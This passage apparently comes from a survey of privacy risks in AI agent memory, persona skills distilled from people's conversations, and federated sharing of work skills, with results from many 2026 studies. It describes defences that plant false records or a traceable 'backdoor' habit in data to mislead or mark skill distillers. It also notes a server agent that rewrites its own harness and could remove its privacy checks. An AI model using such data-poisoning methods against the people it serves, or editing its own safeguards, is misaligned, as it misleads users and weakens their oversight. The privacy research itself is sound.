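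Memory can also change what people go on to reveal. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from a respondent to a US census survey. Each user had 80 conversations with a support agent. The agent read summaries of earlier conversations before replying in one version of the experiment but not in the other. The researchers saved summaries in both versions and regularly had a model guess the attributes from them, so any difference in the guesses came from what happened in the conversations.

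By the later sessions, the model could correctly infer more attributes when the agent used its memory, and the gap generally grew over time. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts. In a later session, the agent assumes the user works shifts, the user confirms it and adds a detail, and the new summary records both. With memory, 38.1% of the agent's replies mentioned an attribute value known only from an earlier session. Users' opening messages disclosed attributes at about the same rate with and without memory. After the agent had replied, 18.5% of users' messages gave an exact value with memory, compared with 12.1% without it.

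To test whether this process reinforces itself, the researchers removed the agent's references to some attributes over ten sessions. Users then disclosed those attributes less often, and the reduction was 2.3 times as large as expected from the effect on the next message alone. This suggests that each reference also made later references more likely.

Users could not easily stop the model from inferring their attributes. Correcting a wrong guess revealed the true value. When users declined to discuss an attribute, the model's next guess moved towards the sensitive possibility, such as having no health insurance. This exposed people for whom it was true and mislabelled others. These users were simulated and may confirm guesses more readily than real ones, but a pilot with eight people gave similar results. Although the researchers had told participants not to state their attributes, the model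 inferred more new ones for every participant when memory was on than when it was off.

Kaneko and colleagues told the agent not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raised it first. In tests with two models, this reduced leakage to about the level without memory, while replies remained as helpful and kept most of their continuity with earlier conversations. Anonymising the user's messages or the stored summaries lost much more of that continuity. The instruction may have worked better than the cautious prompts in *CIMemories* because it forbids specific behaviour, while those prompts rely on the model to judge what each recipient needs to know.

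### Typed placeholders

Instructions to the agent do not stop the company that stores the memory from reading all of it. Masking replaces sensitive text before it leaves the user's device. Developers can also store less by summarising the data, or sanitise a dialogue before making a skill from it.

The simplest mask replaces each private detail with asterisks, which also hides what kind of detail it was. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses typed placeholders instead. A small model on the device finds private details, labels their type and numbers them. The device keeps a table matching each placeholder to the original text and sends only the placeholders to the cloud.

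In the clinic, the device would turn "Ruth Adler cannot take evening slots because of dialysis" into "PERSON_1 cannot take evening slots because of HEALTH_1". The cloud agent can store this sentence and learn from it. When the receptionist asks for a new appointment for Ruth Adler, the device replaces her name with the same placeholder, so the agent can find the right memory. The agent might reply, "PERSON_1 needs a daytime slot because of HEALTH_1." The device restores "Ruth Adler" and "dialysis" before the receptionist reads the reply.

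MemPrivacy lets users choose how much to mask and sorts information into four levels. The lowest covers ordinary tastes and habits, which stay readable. The second covers details that identify someone, such as names and addresses. The third covers details whose exposure could cause serious harm, including health and financial records. The highest covers passwords, access keys and anything else an attacker could use immediately.

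Chen and colleagues tested the method with three memory systems by asking questions about invented users' past conversations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on their own benchmark when they masked the top three levels.

| Protection | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
| Typed placeholders | 64.1% | 67.9% | 37.9% |
| Numbered placeholders without a type | 58.7% | 63.9% | 33.9% |
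| Asterisks, with nothing restored | 38.7% | 26.8% | 21.6% |

Typed placeholders therefore lower the score by at most 1.3 percentage points here, and by at most 1.6 on a second benchmark. Part of their advantage over asterisks comes from restoring the original values, since a system that has discarded a phone number cannot answer a question about it. The comparison with untyped placeholders isolates the benefit of giving the cloud model the type of each missing detail.

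The results provide less evidence about privacy. The researchers define leakage as the chance that an attacker recovers any private detail from what the cloud receives, but instead of attacking the system, they measured how well the device's model finds private details. Their best model scored 86.0 out of 100 on their own benchmark, compared with 78.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 94.5 on the second benchmark, where private details are less frequent. The score gives partial credit for imperfect matches, so it can't be converted directly into a number of missed details. But the test users had about 750 private details each, and missing even 5% would leave more than 35 per person readable in the cloud.

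Even with a perfect detector, the stored details about a patient would remain linked. The memory works because PERSON_1 refers to the same patient in every session, but this also lets the cloud provider collect everything the agent has stored about that patient. Together, those details may be enough to identify the patient and the illness. The clinic would have to mask the patient files its agent reads as well as the receptionist's messages.

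Yang and colleagues tested masking against a different risk, that the agent will disclose a secret in its answer. Their version masked or generalised personal details and did not restore them. The table compares this version with other measures on A-Mem.

| Measure | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed | Answers refusing at least part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.2% | 7.2% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 2.6% |
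| Masking personal details | 0% | 5.2% | 26.9% |
| Removing shared names and identifiers | 5.6% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Filtering the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% | 7.9% |

Masking stopped the disclosures, but the model completed only 5.2% of tasks, compared with 12.8% when it had no history at all, so in this test users would have been better off without a memory. Removing the shared names and identifiers cut disclosure by more than half and hardly changed task completion, but refusals almost doubled, and answers became less helpful on tasks that depended on the content of the memories.

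The best result came from a second model that either deleted forbidden details from the finished answer or blocked the whole answer. This model had an advantage because the researchers told it what each task permitted. In a real system, somebody would have to write those rules. Most of the increase in completed tasks came from tasks that counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information.

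These results are consistent with the small losses in MemPrivacy's tests. MemPrivacy hides details from the cloud provider and restores them for the user, while the masking in MemJoin hides them from the model that writes the answer and from everyone who reads it. If the clinic's device restores "dialysis" in a letter to Adler's employer, the employer will learn of her illness even though typed placeholders hid it from the cloud provider.

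### Hiding the memory from its host

Masking depends on finding every private detail. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) instead encrypts the whole memory and lets the agent work with the original text inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Before sending anything, the user's device can verify which program is running in the enclave.

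An enclave has too little space for years of documents and messages, so Opal keeps them encrypted on an ordinary disk outside it. Encryption alone would still let the operator see which records the enclave fetches. If it fetched the same few blocks whenever the clinic booked physiotherapy, the operator could link those requests and, with some outside knowledge, guess whom they concerned.

Opal hides this pattern with oblivious RAM, a cryptographic method that makes all accesses look alike. For each request, the enclave reads and writes a fixed number of encrypted blocks, including dummies and unrelated records, so the operator can't tell which blocks it needed.

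Fixing the number of disk requests complicates memory search, because many agents follow links from a person to a meeting and then to an email, and the number of steps depends on the question. Opal follows these links inside the enclave, using a small index of people, dates, projects and source types, before making its fixed set of requests to the disk. It also removes expired records during these ordinary accesses, because a separate clean-up would reveal its timing to the operator.

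On a year of synthetic emails, messages, meetings and documents, Opal retrieved the answer to 57.3% of questions using the index, 13 percentage points more than a search by meaning alone. Queries took 2.27 seconds on average. With about 524,000 stored entries, a query moved 11.6 MiB between the disk and the enclave, compared with 4.51 GiB for a system that hides the pattern by loading the entire memory each time. According to Kaviani and colleagues, a major AI provider is considering Opal for a service with millions of users.

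The operator still learns who is connecting, whether a request searches the memory or adds to it, and the lengths of the request and the reply. The security proof does not cover the timing of requests, so a burst of additions every weekday morning could reveal when a clinic writes up its appointments, though not what it writes. The proof also assumes that the enclave is secure. Researchers have found attacks that infer an enclave's secrets from its timing, cache use or power consumption, and Opal relies on the hardware's own defences against them.

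Inside the enclave, the model reads everything in plain text, so Opal does not prevent it from revealing Adler's dialysis to the wrong person or inferring a secret from several harmless records.

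## Personal traits carried into skills distilled from one person's conversations

A persona skill lets an agent work or write as a particular person would. Someone distils it from that person's conversations, emails or documents. It uses the same folder format as other skills, but its instructions describe what the person knows, how they decide and how they phrase things. It is easier to share than an assistant's memory, which usually stays with the service that created it, because anyone who has the skill's file can install it.

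### Making a skill out of a colleague

The best-known tool for this is COLLEAGUE.SKILL, an open-source project that appeared on GitHub in March 2026. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user names the target person and supplies material such as Slack messages, WeChat exports, email archives or screenshots. One set of prompts extracts the person's working methods, such as what they check first when reviewing code. Another extracts how they express themselves and deal with other people. The software writes the results into two editable documents, one for work and one for persona, and combines them in a SKILL.md file. It also produces a separate version of each part, so an agent can load the work part alone.

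A user can correct the skill by typing something like "he would not say that". The tool then updates the skill and archives the previous version, so mistakes can be reversed. However, a private detail removed from the current version stays in the archive until someone clears it.

The tool can also make skills of public figures, or of a friend or partner from private chats. On 28 May 2026, its public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. These figures show that people share such skills but don't measure whether agents do useful work with them. Jiang's *Colleague Skill* describes the project's popularity in China as partly a meme among young workers worried about their jobs. But some companies have tried the idea. China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* describes a gaming media company in Shandong that kept an AI clone of an employee who had resigned. An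 anonymous source at the company said that the employee had consented and that the clone answered routine questions and sent calendar invitations.

The file format does not require consent. Zhou and colleagues recommend explicit participation and limits on what the tool collects, but they leave consent and the lawful use of sources to a separate review. Qian and Yu (2026) point out in *When workers become 'skills'* that former employees often cannot refuse this use of their records and can do little to correct a skill that other people take to represent them.

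### Fifty invented people

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, built AntiSkillBench, a benchmark that measures how much information about a person ends up in a persona skill. They started with 50 invented profiles, each covering demographics, background, personality and communication style. For each profile, a model wrote 50 questions the person might ask an assistant, including requests for calculations and for help designing a tool. It then extended each question into a three-round conversation, producing 2,500 dialogues with 7,500 user turns.

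The researchers turned each person's dialogues into skills in three ways. Direct Distill produces the skill from the whole history in one step. Three-stage Distill first lists the person's attributes, then derives rules of behaviour from them, and finally writes the skill. Colleague Distill adapts the persona half of COLLEAGUE.SKILL, which summarises the person's character and reasoning before building the skill. GPT 5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash each made its own skills and then ran the agents that used them. The researchers estimate that a skill made with GPT 5.4 cost about $1.40 on average.

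The first measure, Skill Coverage, is the share of a person's profile that the skill reflects. GPT 5.4, acting as judge, reads the skill and answers one yes-or-no question for each of 24 items in the profile. Suppose the clinic distils a skill from the conversations of its receptionist, Carol Webb, and a judge checks eight items.

| Item in the profile | What the skill contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
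| Name: Carol Webb | Nothing | 0 |
| Age: 58 | Nothing | 0 |
| Occupation: clinic receptionist | "Handles bookings for a clinic" | 1 |
| Education: secretarial college | Nothing | 0 |
| Conscientiousness: high | "Confirms every change twice" | 1 |
| Sentence style: short | "Keep requests to one line" | 1 |
| Tone: dry | "Dry, never chatty" | 1 |
| Vocabulary: starts with "Right, so" | "Open with 'Right, so'" | 1 |

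Skill Coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. The skill omits Webb's name and age, but anyone who has worked with her would probably recognise her from it.

Field QA Accuracy measures how much someone who can't see the skill file could learn about the person by questioning an agent that uses the skill. The agent answers a fixed questionnaire as if it were the person, and the judge compares its answers with the profile.

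VocabGain measures imitation. The researchers compiled words and phrases typical of each person and counted how many appeared, exactly or in similar wording, in text from three agents: one with the skill, one with no information about the person, and one with the full profile. If *r* is the share of phrases that appeared, then

VocabGain = (*r*<sub>skill</sub> − *r*<sub>none</sub>) / (*r*<sub>profile</sub> − *r*<sub>none</sub>).

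If the three agents used 30%, 10% and 50% of the phrases respectively, VocabGain would be 20/40, or 50%. A score of 100% means the skill worked as well as the full profile. It doesn't mean the text would convince friends that the person wrote it, because the formula compares one model's imitation with another's.

The table shows the results for GPT 5.4. The last two columns are for Three-stage Distill.

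| Category | Coverage, Three-stage | Coverage, Direct | Coverage, Colleague | Field QA Accuracy | VocabGain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 19.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 22.3% |
| Background | 62.5% | 58.0% | 20.5% | 49.1% | 37.1% |
| Personality | 69.0% | 75.7% | 71.0% | 48.1% | 17.6% |
| Communication style | 92.0% | 92.0% | 88.0% | 75.9% | 87.7% |
| Overall | 66.2% | 63.6% | 55.2% | 56.0% | 31.3% |

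All three methods kept far more of the person's communication style than of their demographics. The overall coverage figure gives more weight to style than to demographics because nine of the 24 items concern style and only five are demographic. The other two models gave similar results, with overall coverage between 60.2% and 65.3%. Colleague Distill had the lowest coverage of the three methods with GPT 5.4 but the highest with Claude Haiku 4.5, so a developer can't assume that one method is safer.

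The low demographic scores are weak evidence that distillation removes names and ages, because the model that wrote the questions had instructions not to mention the person's key characteristics explicitly. The dialogues therefore contained few such details for the distiller to copy.

An agent can also correctly answer questions about information the judge didn't find in the skill. With Direct Distill, GPT 5.4 answered 29.4% of the demographic questions correctly, although the skills covered only 2.4% of the demographic items. The agent may have inferred some answers from indirect clues and guessed others, since the questionnaire includes broad questions such as the person's life stage and country of birth. The researchers did not give the questionnaire to an agent without a skill, so it is unknown how much of the 56.0% overall accuracy came from lucky guesses.

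### From scattered remarks to one file

One of the invented people is a critic of television films. In separate conversations, she asks for help with a review, for a reply to intrusive questions about marriage and babies now that she is in her thirties, and for series that capture the mood of Seattle because she is homesick. The skill distilled from her dialogues combines such details, describing her as a critic who also teaches, is probably in her thirties and may have some attachment to Seattle. It also lists her favourite openings, such as "What's interesting is...". The distiller attached a confidence level to its inferences and left out her employer, current city and gender because it found too little support for them.

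Xiang and colleagues call it risk concentration when a skill gathers personal traits that were scattered across many conversations. Someone who reads the skill can learn in a minute what would otherwise take dozens of conversations to piece together, and doesn't need access to the conversations. Distillation is meant to extract patterns that will be useful in later tasks, so it tends to keep recurring habits, which also make a person recognisable. It may well drop a private fact that the person mentioned once.

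The experiment supports this argument but does not measure concentration, because the researchers never compared an attacker who had the skill with one who had the original dialogues. Somebody with all the dialogues and a good model could presumably learn at least as much. In a smaller test with five of the profiles, skills made from five dialogues per person had 50.0% coverage, compared with 63.3% for skills made from all 50. Limiting how much history a distiller can read would therefore have protected these people only a little.

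Removing names beforehand does not stop a model from inferring personal traits either. Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, using the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 real users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After they excluded messages in which users stated demographic facts about themselves, such as age, gender or religion, a model inferred each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, where 1 is perfect. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

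Country was probably the easiest trait to infer, since many of the Brazilians could be identified by their use of Portuguese. Gender is a better test of inference from indirect signs, and the model relied heavily on stereotypes to guess it. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and it classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It also failed to identify the age group of any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A distiller that reasons this way could write a false description of the user into a skill, and every agent that loads the skill would then repeat it.

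The risk can also arise from a single conversation. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one exchange.

### Objections to the benchmark

AntiSkillBench's dialogues reveal more than ordinary conversations would, because the model that wrote the questions had to reflect each key characteristic in at least five of them and imitate the person's style throughout. Real users also ask for recipes and paste in error messages. In Zaman and Garimella's data, 34.5% of messages contained personal information. But those users averaged roughly a thousand messages each, compared with 150 per person in AntiSkillBench, so a real history may contain just as many clues, spread more thinly.

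The invented dialogues probably overstate leakage most for personality. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews with real people and compared the models' personality ratings with the people's own. The highest correlation was a weak 0.27. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained a classifier on ChatGPT logs from 668 people. Its accuracy reached 60% at best, according to Desmarais (2026) in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. Current models may do better, since the first study used models from 2025 and the second used a small classifier. Still, the 69–76% personality coverage in AntiSkillBench is not a reasonable estimate for real people.

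The judging is another weakness. GPT 5.4 judged every skill, including those it had made, and Xiang and colleagues report no check against human judgments. The judge was also given the correct answer and asked whether the skill reflected it, which may lead it to accept vague matches. For example, many people's skills would match "high conscientiousness". Judging each skill against somebody else's profile would have shown how often this happens. VocabGain is less affected because it subtracts the score of an agent that has no information about the person.

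For some of the traits the benchmark counts, high coverage only shows that a persona skill works, since the skill is meant to imitate the person. If Carol Webb wants an agent to draft emails in her voice, 92% coverage of her communication style is a success. The agent has much less need for her birthplace or education. AntiSkillBench does not record which items a user would want to keep, or test whether the skills help with any task, so its scores combine useful personalisation with needless exposure. The difference between the two would hardly matter to Webb if the clinic made the skill without asking her.

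A skill that records only how someone works might expose less about them, but Xiang and colleagues tested only the persona half of COLLEAGUE.SKILL, so their results provide little evidence about its work-only version. They also did not look for information about third parties, although a receptionist's conversations would contain many details about patients.

### Rewriting, misleading and marking the conversations

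Xiang and colleagues assumed that the person has no control over the distiller or the finished skill file, so the three defences they tested all change the dialogues before distillation.

Privacy Sanitization rewrites each message before the assistant receives it. It keeps the task but removes personal details and characteristic phrasing, and it varies the replacement style so that the rewriting doesn't create a new recognisable pattern. Adversarial Obfuscation leaves the original dialogue unchanged but adds a message with false personal details at the end. For example, the added message might say that a project management student is an engineer in the petrochemical industry. The false details stay consistent across dialogues so that they describe a believable but different person.

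The table shows the overall scores with GPT 5.4.

| Measure and distillation method | No defence | Sanitised dialogues | False messages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Coverage, Three-stage | 66.2% | 51.7% | 59.0% |
| Skill Coverage, Direct | 63.6% | 51.7% | 58.8% |
| Skill Coverage, Colleague | 55.2% | 48.3% | 52.6% |
| Field QA Accuracy, Three-stage | 56.0% | 47.5% | 53.4% |
| Field QA Accuracy, Direct | 54.2% | 40.6% | 46.4% |
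| Field QA Accuracy, Colleague | 50.2% | 44.6% | 48.3% |
| VocabGain, Three-stage | 31.3% | 9.7% | 35.1% |
| VocabGain, Direct | 29.4% | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| VocabGain, Colleague | 19.4% | 14.4% | 20.9% |

Sanitising worked best against imitation of the person's wording. With Direct Distill, VocabGain for communication style fell from 87.3% to 6.5%. Personality was much harder to hide, with coverage falling only from 75.7% to 70.0%. A rewriter can replace "What's interesting is" with a plain question, but the critic will still ask for a stricter second draft, and the distiller can learn from that. The researchers did not measure whether the assistant's answers remained as useful after rewriting.

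The false messages had less effect. Coverage fell by 2.6 to 7.2 percentage points, and VocabGain rose slightly in two of the three cases. A distiller given three genuine messages and one false one can still extract a great deal from the genuine ones.

The third defence, Semantic-level Backdoor Injection, plants a rare habit in the dialogues so that the person can later show that someone copied them. It does not hide anything. In this test, the simulated user added a short comment on their mood, such as "(deadline brain today)", whenever they asked the assistant to check a number. The wording changed each time, so a search for repeated text would not find it.

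With GPT 5.4 and Three-stage Distill, the judge found the habit in 98.0% of skills. Agents using the skills also showed it in 82.6% of their messages asking for a number to be checked when the researchers had planted it during the conversations, and in 52.4% when it was added afterwards. Skills from unmarked dialogues produced the same behaviour 8.5% of the time, so a single occurrence would be poor evidence of copying.

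Colleague Distill removed most of the marks as a side effect. The judge found the habit in at most 40.0% of those skills, and the agents never displayed it. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the method reduced the habit to a general tendency to verify things and lost the odd detail that made it traceable. With Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the mark remained visible in at least 90% of skills under every method. A surviving mark helps only someone who can inspect the suspected skill or question its agent, and only after the copying has happened.

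### Adding records to spoil the skill

Sanitising a skill file doesn't help someone whose employer already holds years of their email. The tool Anti-Distill can remove valuable personal knowledge from skill files that employees write themselves, but an employer with the original emails can make another skill from them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2027) ask in *CounterPersona* what such a person can still do if they can add new records but can't change or withdraw old ones.

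The CounterPersona method has a model read the person's history and decide which way they lean on 16 traits of personality and communication. It then reverses every trait and works out which of the reversed traits could naturally appear together in one remark. For a polite, orderly employee, it might write an email that brusquely dismisses the need for an agenda. A final rewrite turns the remark into a lasting preference ("I never bother with agendas"), because a distiller might otherwise ignore it as a passing mood. The added text makes up about 20% of the enlarged archive.

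Wang and colleagues used four distillation tools to make one skill from each original archive and another from the enlarged one. Three models then rated the difference between the two skills from 0 to 100. For ten fictional people from a collection of written dialogues, the average difference was 64.2 with CounterPersona and 23.6 with ordinary added conversation. For ten employees of the energy company Enron, whose emails are public, it was 43.5 with CounterPersona and 21.6 with a simple instruction to write emails unlike the person's usual behaviour. On the fictional dialogues, a random set of 16 traits still produced a difference of 53.4, so reversing the person's actual traits helped but wasn't essential.

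A larger difference does not necessarily mean better privacy, because the ratings measure how much the skill changed, not how many true facts it still contained. A skill could acquire a false personality and still contain the person's occupation and home town. The false messages in AntiSkillBench left most of the true profile in place, which is a reason to doubt that CounterPersona would remove it.

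A distiller can also try to ignore the additions. On one fictional profile, the researchers told each tool to leave out unnatural, irrelevant or unsupported content. The difference was still 68.9 for one tool but only 10.9 for another. They did not test the simpler countermeasure of using only records from before the person had any reason to interfere.

The amount of new text needed would be a serious problem outside the experiment. Each Enron archive contained only ten emails, so adding two was enough. Someone with 10,000 emails of similar length would have to add about 2,500 to reach the same 20%. They would also have to send those emails to real colleagues, who would see a polite person become rude.

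## Work skills learned from logs and shared between users

Developers want a work skill, such as one for reconciling two spreadsheets, to keep the method from the logs and leave out everything about the people and companies in them. A persona skill, by contrast, is useful because it describes a particular person. Users have a reason to share work skills, since each user encounters only some of the ways a task can go wrong.

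Pooling users' logs would expose everything in them. In FederatedSkill, by Yang and colleagues, each user's agent instead condenses its own logs and uploads only a skill patch, which is a set of changes to its skills. The idea comes from federated learning, in which many devices train one model together by keeping their data and sending a server only changes to the model's weights. Unlike changes to weights, a skill patch is ordinary text, so a person can read it before it is uploaded.

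### How a patch reaches other users

After each task, the user's own model writes a patch containing the full text of every skill file to add or change, a list of files to delete, the task's score and a one-sentence reason. The server never receives the log or the task's input files, but the model's provider may. In the experiments, the agents used models from Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot through those companies' online services, so the companies received the text the models used to write the patches.

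On the server, another agent merges the patches in two stages. It first updates a table of the kinds of task seen so far, noting whether each user's skills handle the task, fail at it or don't cover it. It then edits each user's skill library separately, but can read all users' patches and current skills while doing so. It is instructed to prefer applying a successful patch whole over blending pieces of several. It records the source and reason for every change, which could later help to trace a skill back to a deleted log. Each user's agent uses the edited library in the next round.

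Sharing patches among three identical agents raised their average success rate from 37.4% to 45.8%. When the agents ran on different models, separate libraries gave success rates 9.8 to 12.2 percentage points higher than a single shared skill on five kinds of task.

One rule shared in these experiments contained both a useful lesson and an unwanted detail. An agent running on the model Qwen had to plan production capacity and worked out how to avoid counting the first week's demand twice. Its first patch tied the rule to week 4, the week used in that task, despite an instruction in the prompt to leave out task-specific values. Two rounds later, it uploaded a general version that referred to "first_period". An agent running on a different model, Kimi, then used the rule to solve a planning problem that a Kimi agent without shared skills got wrong. "Week 4" is harmless, but it was on the server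 for two rounds before the correction, and a customer's name in the same patch would have been there just as long.

Specific details can also make a skill worse. In another run, an agent wrote a table of the field names from four earlier tasks, such as "closed_departments", and the server passed the table to one of the other two users. That user's agent relied on it in a task about data-centre hardware, which the table did not cover, and used the wrong field names. The third user's agent, which did not have the table, read the names from the task and succeeded.

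### What the patches revealed

Yang and colleagues tested the privacy of 54 patches from three users, six kinds of task and three rounds. For each patch, a model read the full log, listed its entities, such as names, file paths and numbers, and labelled each one as sensitive, necessary for the task or neutral. Words like "inventory" counted as necessary because a skill for stock control could hardly avoid them. The researchers left these out of the results, which left 1,123 sensitive entities.

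An entity counted as leaked if it appeared word for word in the examined text, or if two judge models from different companies both found that the text revealed it. The leakage rate is the number of leaked entities divided by the number of sensitive entities in the logs. The table gives the reported rates and the counts calculated from them.

| Text examined | Leakage rate | Entities leaked |
|---|---|---|
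| Raw logs | 100% | 1,123 |
| Simple summary | 52.00% | 584 |
| Public task description | 22.53% | 253 |
| Patches sent to the server | 5.08% | 57 |
| Accumulated skill libraries after the last round | 3.12% | 35 |
| Merged patches sent back to users | 0.09% | 1 |
| Patches from an unrelated kind of task | 0.09% | 1 |

The raw logs score 100% by definition, because the entities came from them. The public description contains only what an outsider could learn from the name of the task, yet it revealed more than a fifth of the entities, so many of the details labeled "sensitive" were not secret. The patches scored well below this figure, so a skill can reveal less than the public description does, although Yang and colleagues call the figure a floor.

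The 5.08% leak rate is hard to interpret because the 57 entities that leaked through the patches may include some of the 253 that were already public. The rate for entities that were actually private could be anywhere from zero, if all 57 were already public, to 6.6% (57 of the other 870), if none were.

The model that wrote the simple summary had no instruction to generalise and stayed close to the log's wording. Yang and colleagues credit their instruction to generalise with the tenfold drop from 52.00% to 5.08%. The comparison supports them, although a summary so close to the log is a weak baseline.

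Only 5.08% of the sensitive entities leaked, but each log held about 21 of them, so the 54 patches contained 57 leaks, slightly more than one per patch. If later patches leak at the same rate, a user should expect about 11 leaks from 10 patches and 106 from 100. A user who completed the whole benchmark would upload 166 patches and leak about 175 entities. Some of these would be repeats, especially in patches about the same project, and some would be public anyway.

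The 5.08% figure covers what the server's operator can see. Other users receive the merged patches, which revealed only one entity, no more than patches from an unrelated kind of task did. This is the most reassuring result in the audit. However, the accumulated libraries revealed 35 entities, and an agent works from its whole library, not just the latest patch. Some of the 35 may be users' own details in their own libraries, which would expose nothing to other users, although the merging agent can still read them all.

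Most of what leaked was not obviously personal. File names, bank accounts and prices never leaked through the patches, but unexplained constants leaked 12.1% of the time. Whether a constant matters depends on the business, since it might be the number of weeks in a plan or the discount a company gives its largest customer.

### Planted secrets and guessed tasks

The benchmark contained no real personal data, so Yang and colleagues also ran a test with canaries, which are unique made-up secrets planted in data to see whether they reappear later. The six canaries were two names, an employee number, a number in the format of a US social security number, an internal email address and a confidential project code. The researchers planted them in nine logs about pay planning, in the user's request, the agent's reasoning and a tool's result. A model then wrote a patch from each log. No canary appeared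 in any patch (0 leaks in 54 checks).

If the 54 checks were independent, a true leakage rate of up to about 5% could still plausibly produce no leaks. But six checks shared each patch, so they were not fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger. The canaries were also easy to recognise as private and irrelevant to the task. A model is more likely to keep a detail that helped it succeed, such as which supplier's invoices need a different date format.

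In the last test, a model was given only a patch and tried to reconstruct the original task description. The researchers measured how close the reconstruction was in meaning to the original, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Reconstructions from patches scored 0.532, compared with 0.357 for unrelated patches and 0.799 for simple summaries. The score for patches is about 40% of the way from unrelated patches to summaries, although Yang and colleagues conclude that a patch reveals little more about the task than an unrelated patch would. Patches could hardly reveal much less, since a skill for planning production has to mention planning production. But for some users, even revealing the subject of a skill is too much. A company preparing a takeover, for example, might not want anyone to know that its agent has been learning to value a competitor.

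### Checks before and after upload

FederatedSkill relies on the model that writes the patch to leave private details out. *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two safeguards before anything is uploaded. Its agents share a few edits to named rules and a summary of what went wrong in the tasks. A model first replaces names, file paths and identifiers in this text with typed placeholders. An auditor then checks the result against a fixed list of private values taken from the user's data and sends it back for another rewrite if it finds any.

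On a question-answering task, 81% of the rewritten uploads passed the audit at the first attempt, compared with 33% of the original texts. The other two-thirds of the originals contained at least one value from the list. This may be partly because the instructions for writing the edits require the model to justify every edit with evidence from the logs. The shared skill performed almost as well as one learned from pooled data, with a median gap of 0.8 percentage points across nine combinations of task and model.

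A pass means only that the text contains nothing on the list. A model writes the list by copying exact values from a sample of the user's data, and it is instructed to keep the list short and precise so that the auditor doesn't reject too much. A paraphrase of a listed value would still pass. Lan and colleagues also warn that neither check limits what someone could infer from the sequence of accepted edits, and they recommend adding a formal guarantee such as differential privacy where users need one.

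A skill can reveal who contributed it even after every name is removed. Nan Chen and colleagues presented SkillLadder, a system for many users, in 2026. Lin and colleagues report that its scrubbing removed all the tracked entities from the skills, but the skills could still be matched to their contributors more often than by chance. The choice of tools, the order of steps and the kind of work can all point to a particular contributor. If ten clinics share skills and only one of them treats dialysis patients, a rule about dialysis and evening appointments identifies that clinic. A reader who knows the clinic has far fewer patients to consider.

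In *Federation over Harness* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026), the system developed its own privacy checks. A harness is the software around a model, including its prompts, tools and workflow. Each agent writes a reflection on its own log and uploads only that reflection. A server agent uses the reflections to rewrite the harness that all the agents share, and it also rewrites its own. The researchers' written guide was mainly about performing tasks well, but over 15 rounds of everyday tasks, the agents' harness began to check uploads for token IDs, and the server added a step to keep client identifiers and answers out of the shared insights.

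This shows that such a system can detect some leaks without a designer listing them in advance, but users can't rely much on that protection. The server's privacy step appeared only in the eighth version, so earlier rounds ran without it, and the server could rewrite or remove it later. The server also supplies the software that selects what clients upload, so users have to trust whoever controls the server.

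The same experiments suggest that agents can share less without performing worse. Agents that uploaded raw logs instead of reflections scored 73.45 on the tasks used for learning, compared with 94.47 for the full system. The raw logs were too long for the server's model to read at once. In this case, condensing the logs before sharing them improved performance and also removed material that nobody else needed.

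Automated detectors can miss leaks in other ways. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) cites a study of 17,022 published skills that found credential leaks in 520 of them. In 76.3% of the cases, finding the problem required reading the instructions and the code together. A scanner that checks each file alone could miss, for example, an instruction to print a setting that a script has filled with a password. Models used as judges can also miss leaks. The FederatedSkill audit counted a paraphrase as a leak only if both judges recognised it, which prevents false alarms but also lowers the reported leakage rate.

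### When the method is the secret

All these checks look for details about people, places and files, and treat the method that remains as safe to share. But a company may care more about the method. A pricing formula, the threshold at which a bank refers a loan to a human, or a laboratory's order of tests can be worth more than any customer's name. The FederatedSkill audit would probably not have counted many of these as leaks, because a procedure is necessary for the task. The rule about the first week's demand reached another user as the designers intended, and a confidential formula would have been shared in the same way.

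No detector can tell from the text alone whether a procedure is a trade secret, since it may look like any other instruction. The owner has to decide which procedures the agent may share, preferably before the agent writes a patch. Keeping skills private also has commercial value. The marketplace Claw Mart reported more than $100,000 in payments to skill creators by July 2026. Some providers keep a skill on their own servers and sell only the work of an agent that uses it.

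Geng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Matter*, tested whether customers could reconstruct such a hidden skill by watching the agent work. Many services display the agent's tool calls and their results so that users can follow its progress and interrupt it. The researchers first compared three skills for editing spreadsheets and found that each left a recognisable pattern. For example, the agent wrote formulas and then recalculated the sheet when using one skill, but computed the values itself and entered them directly when using another.

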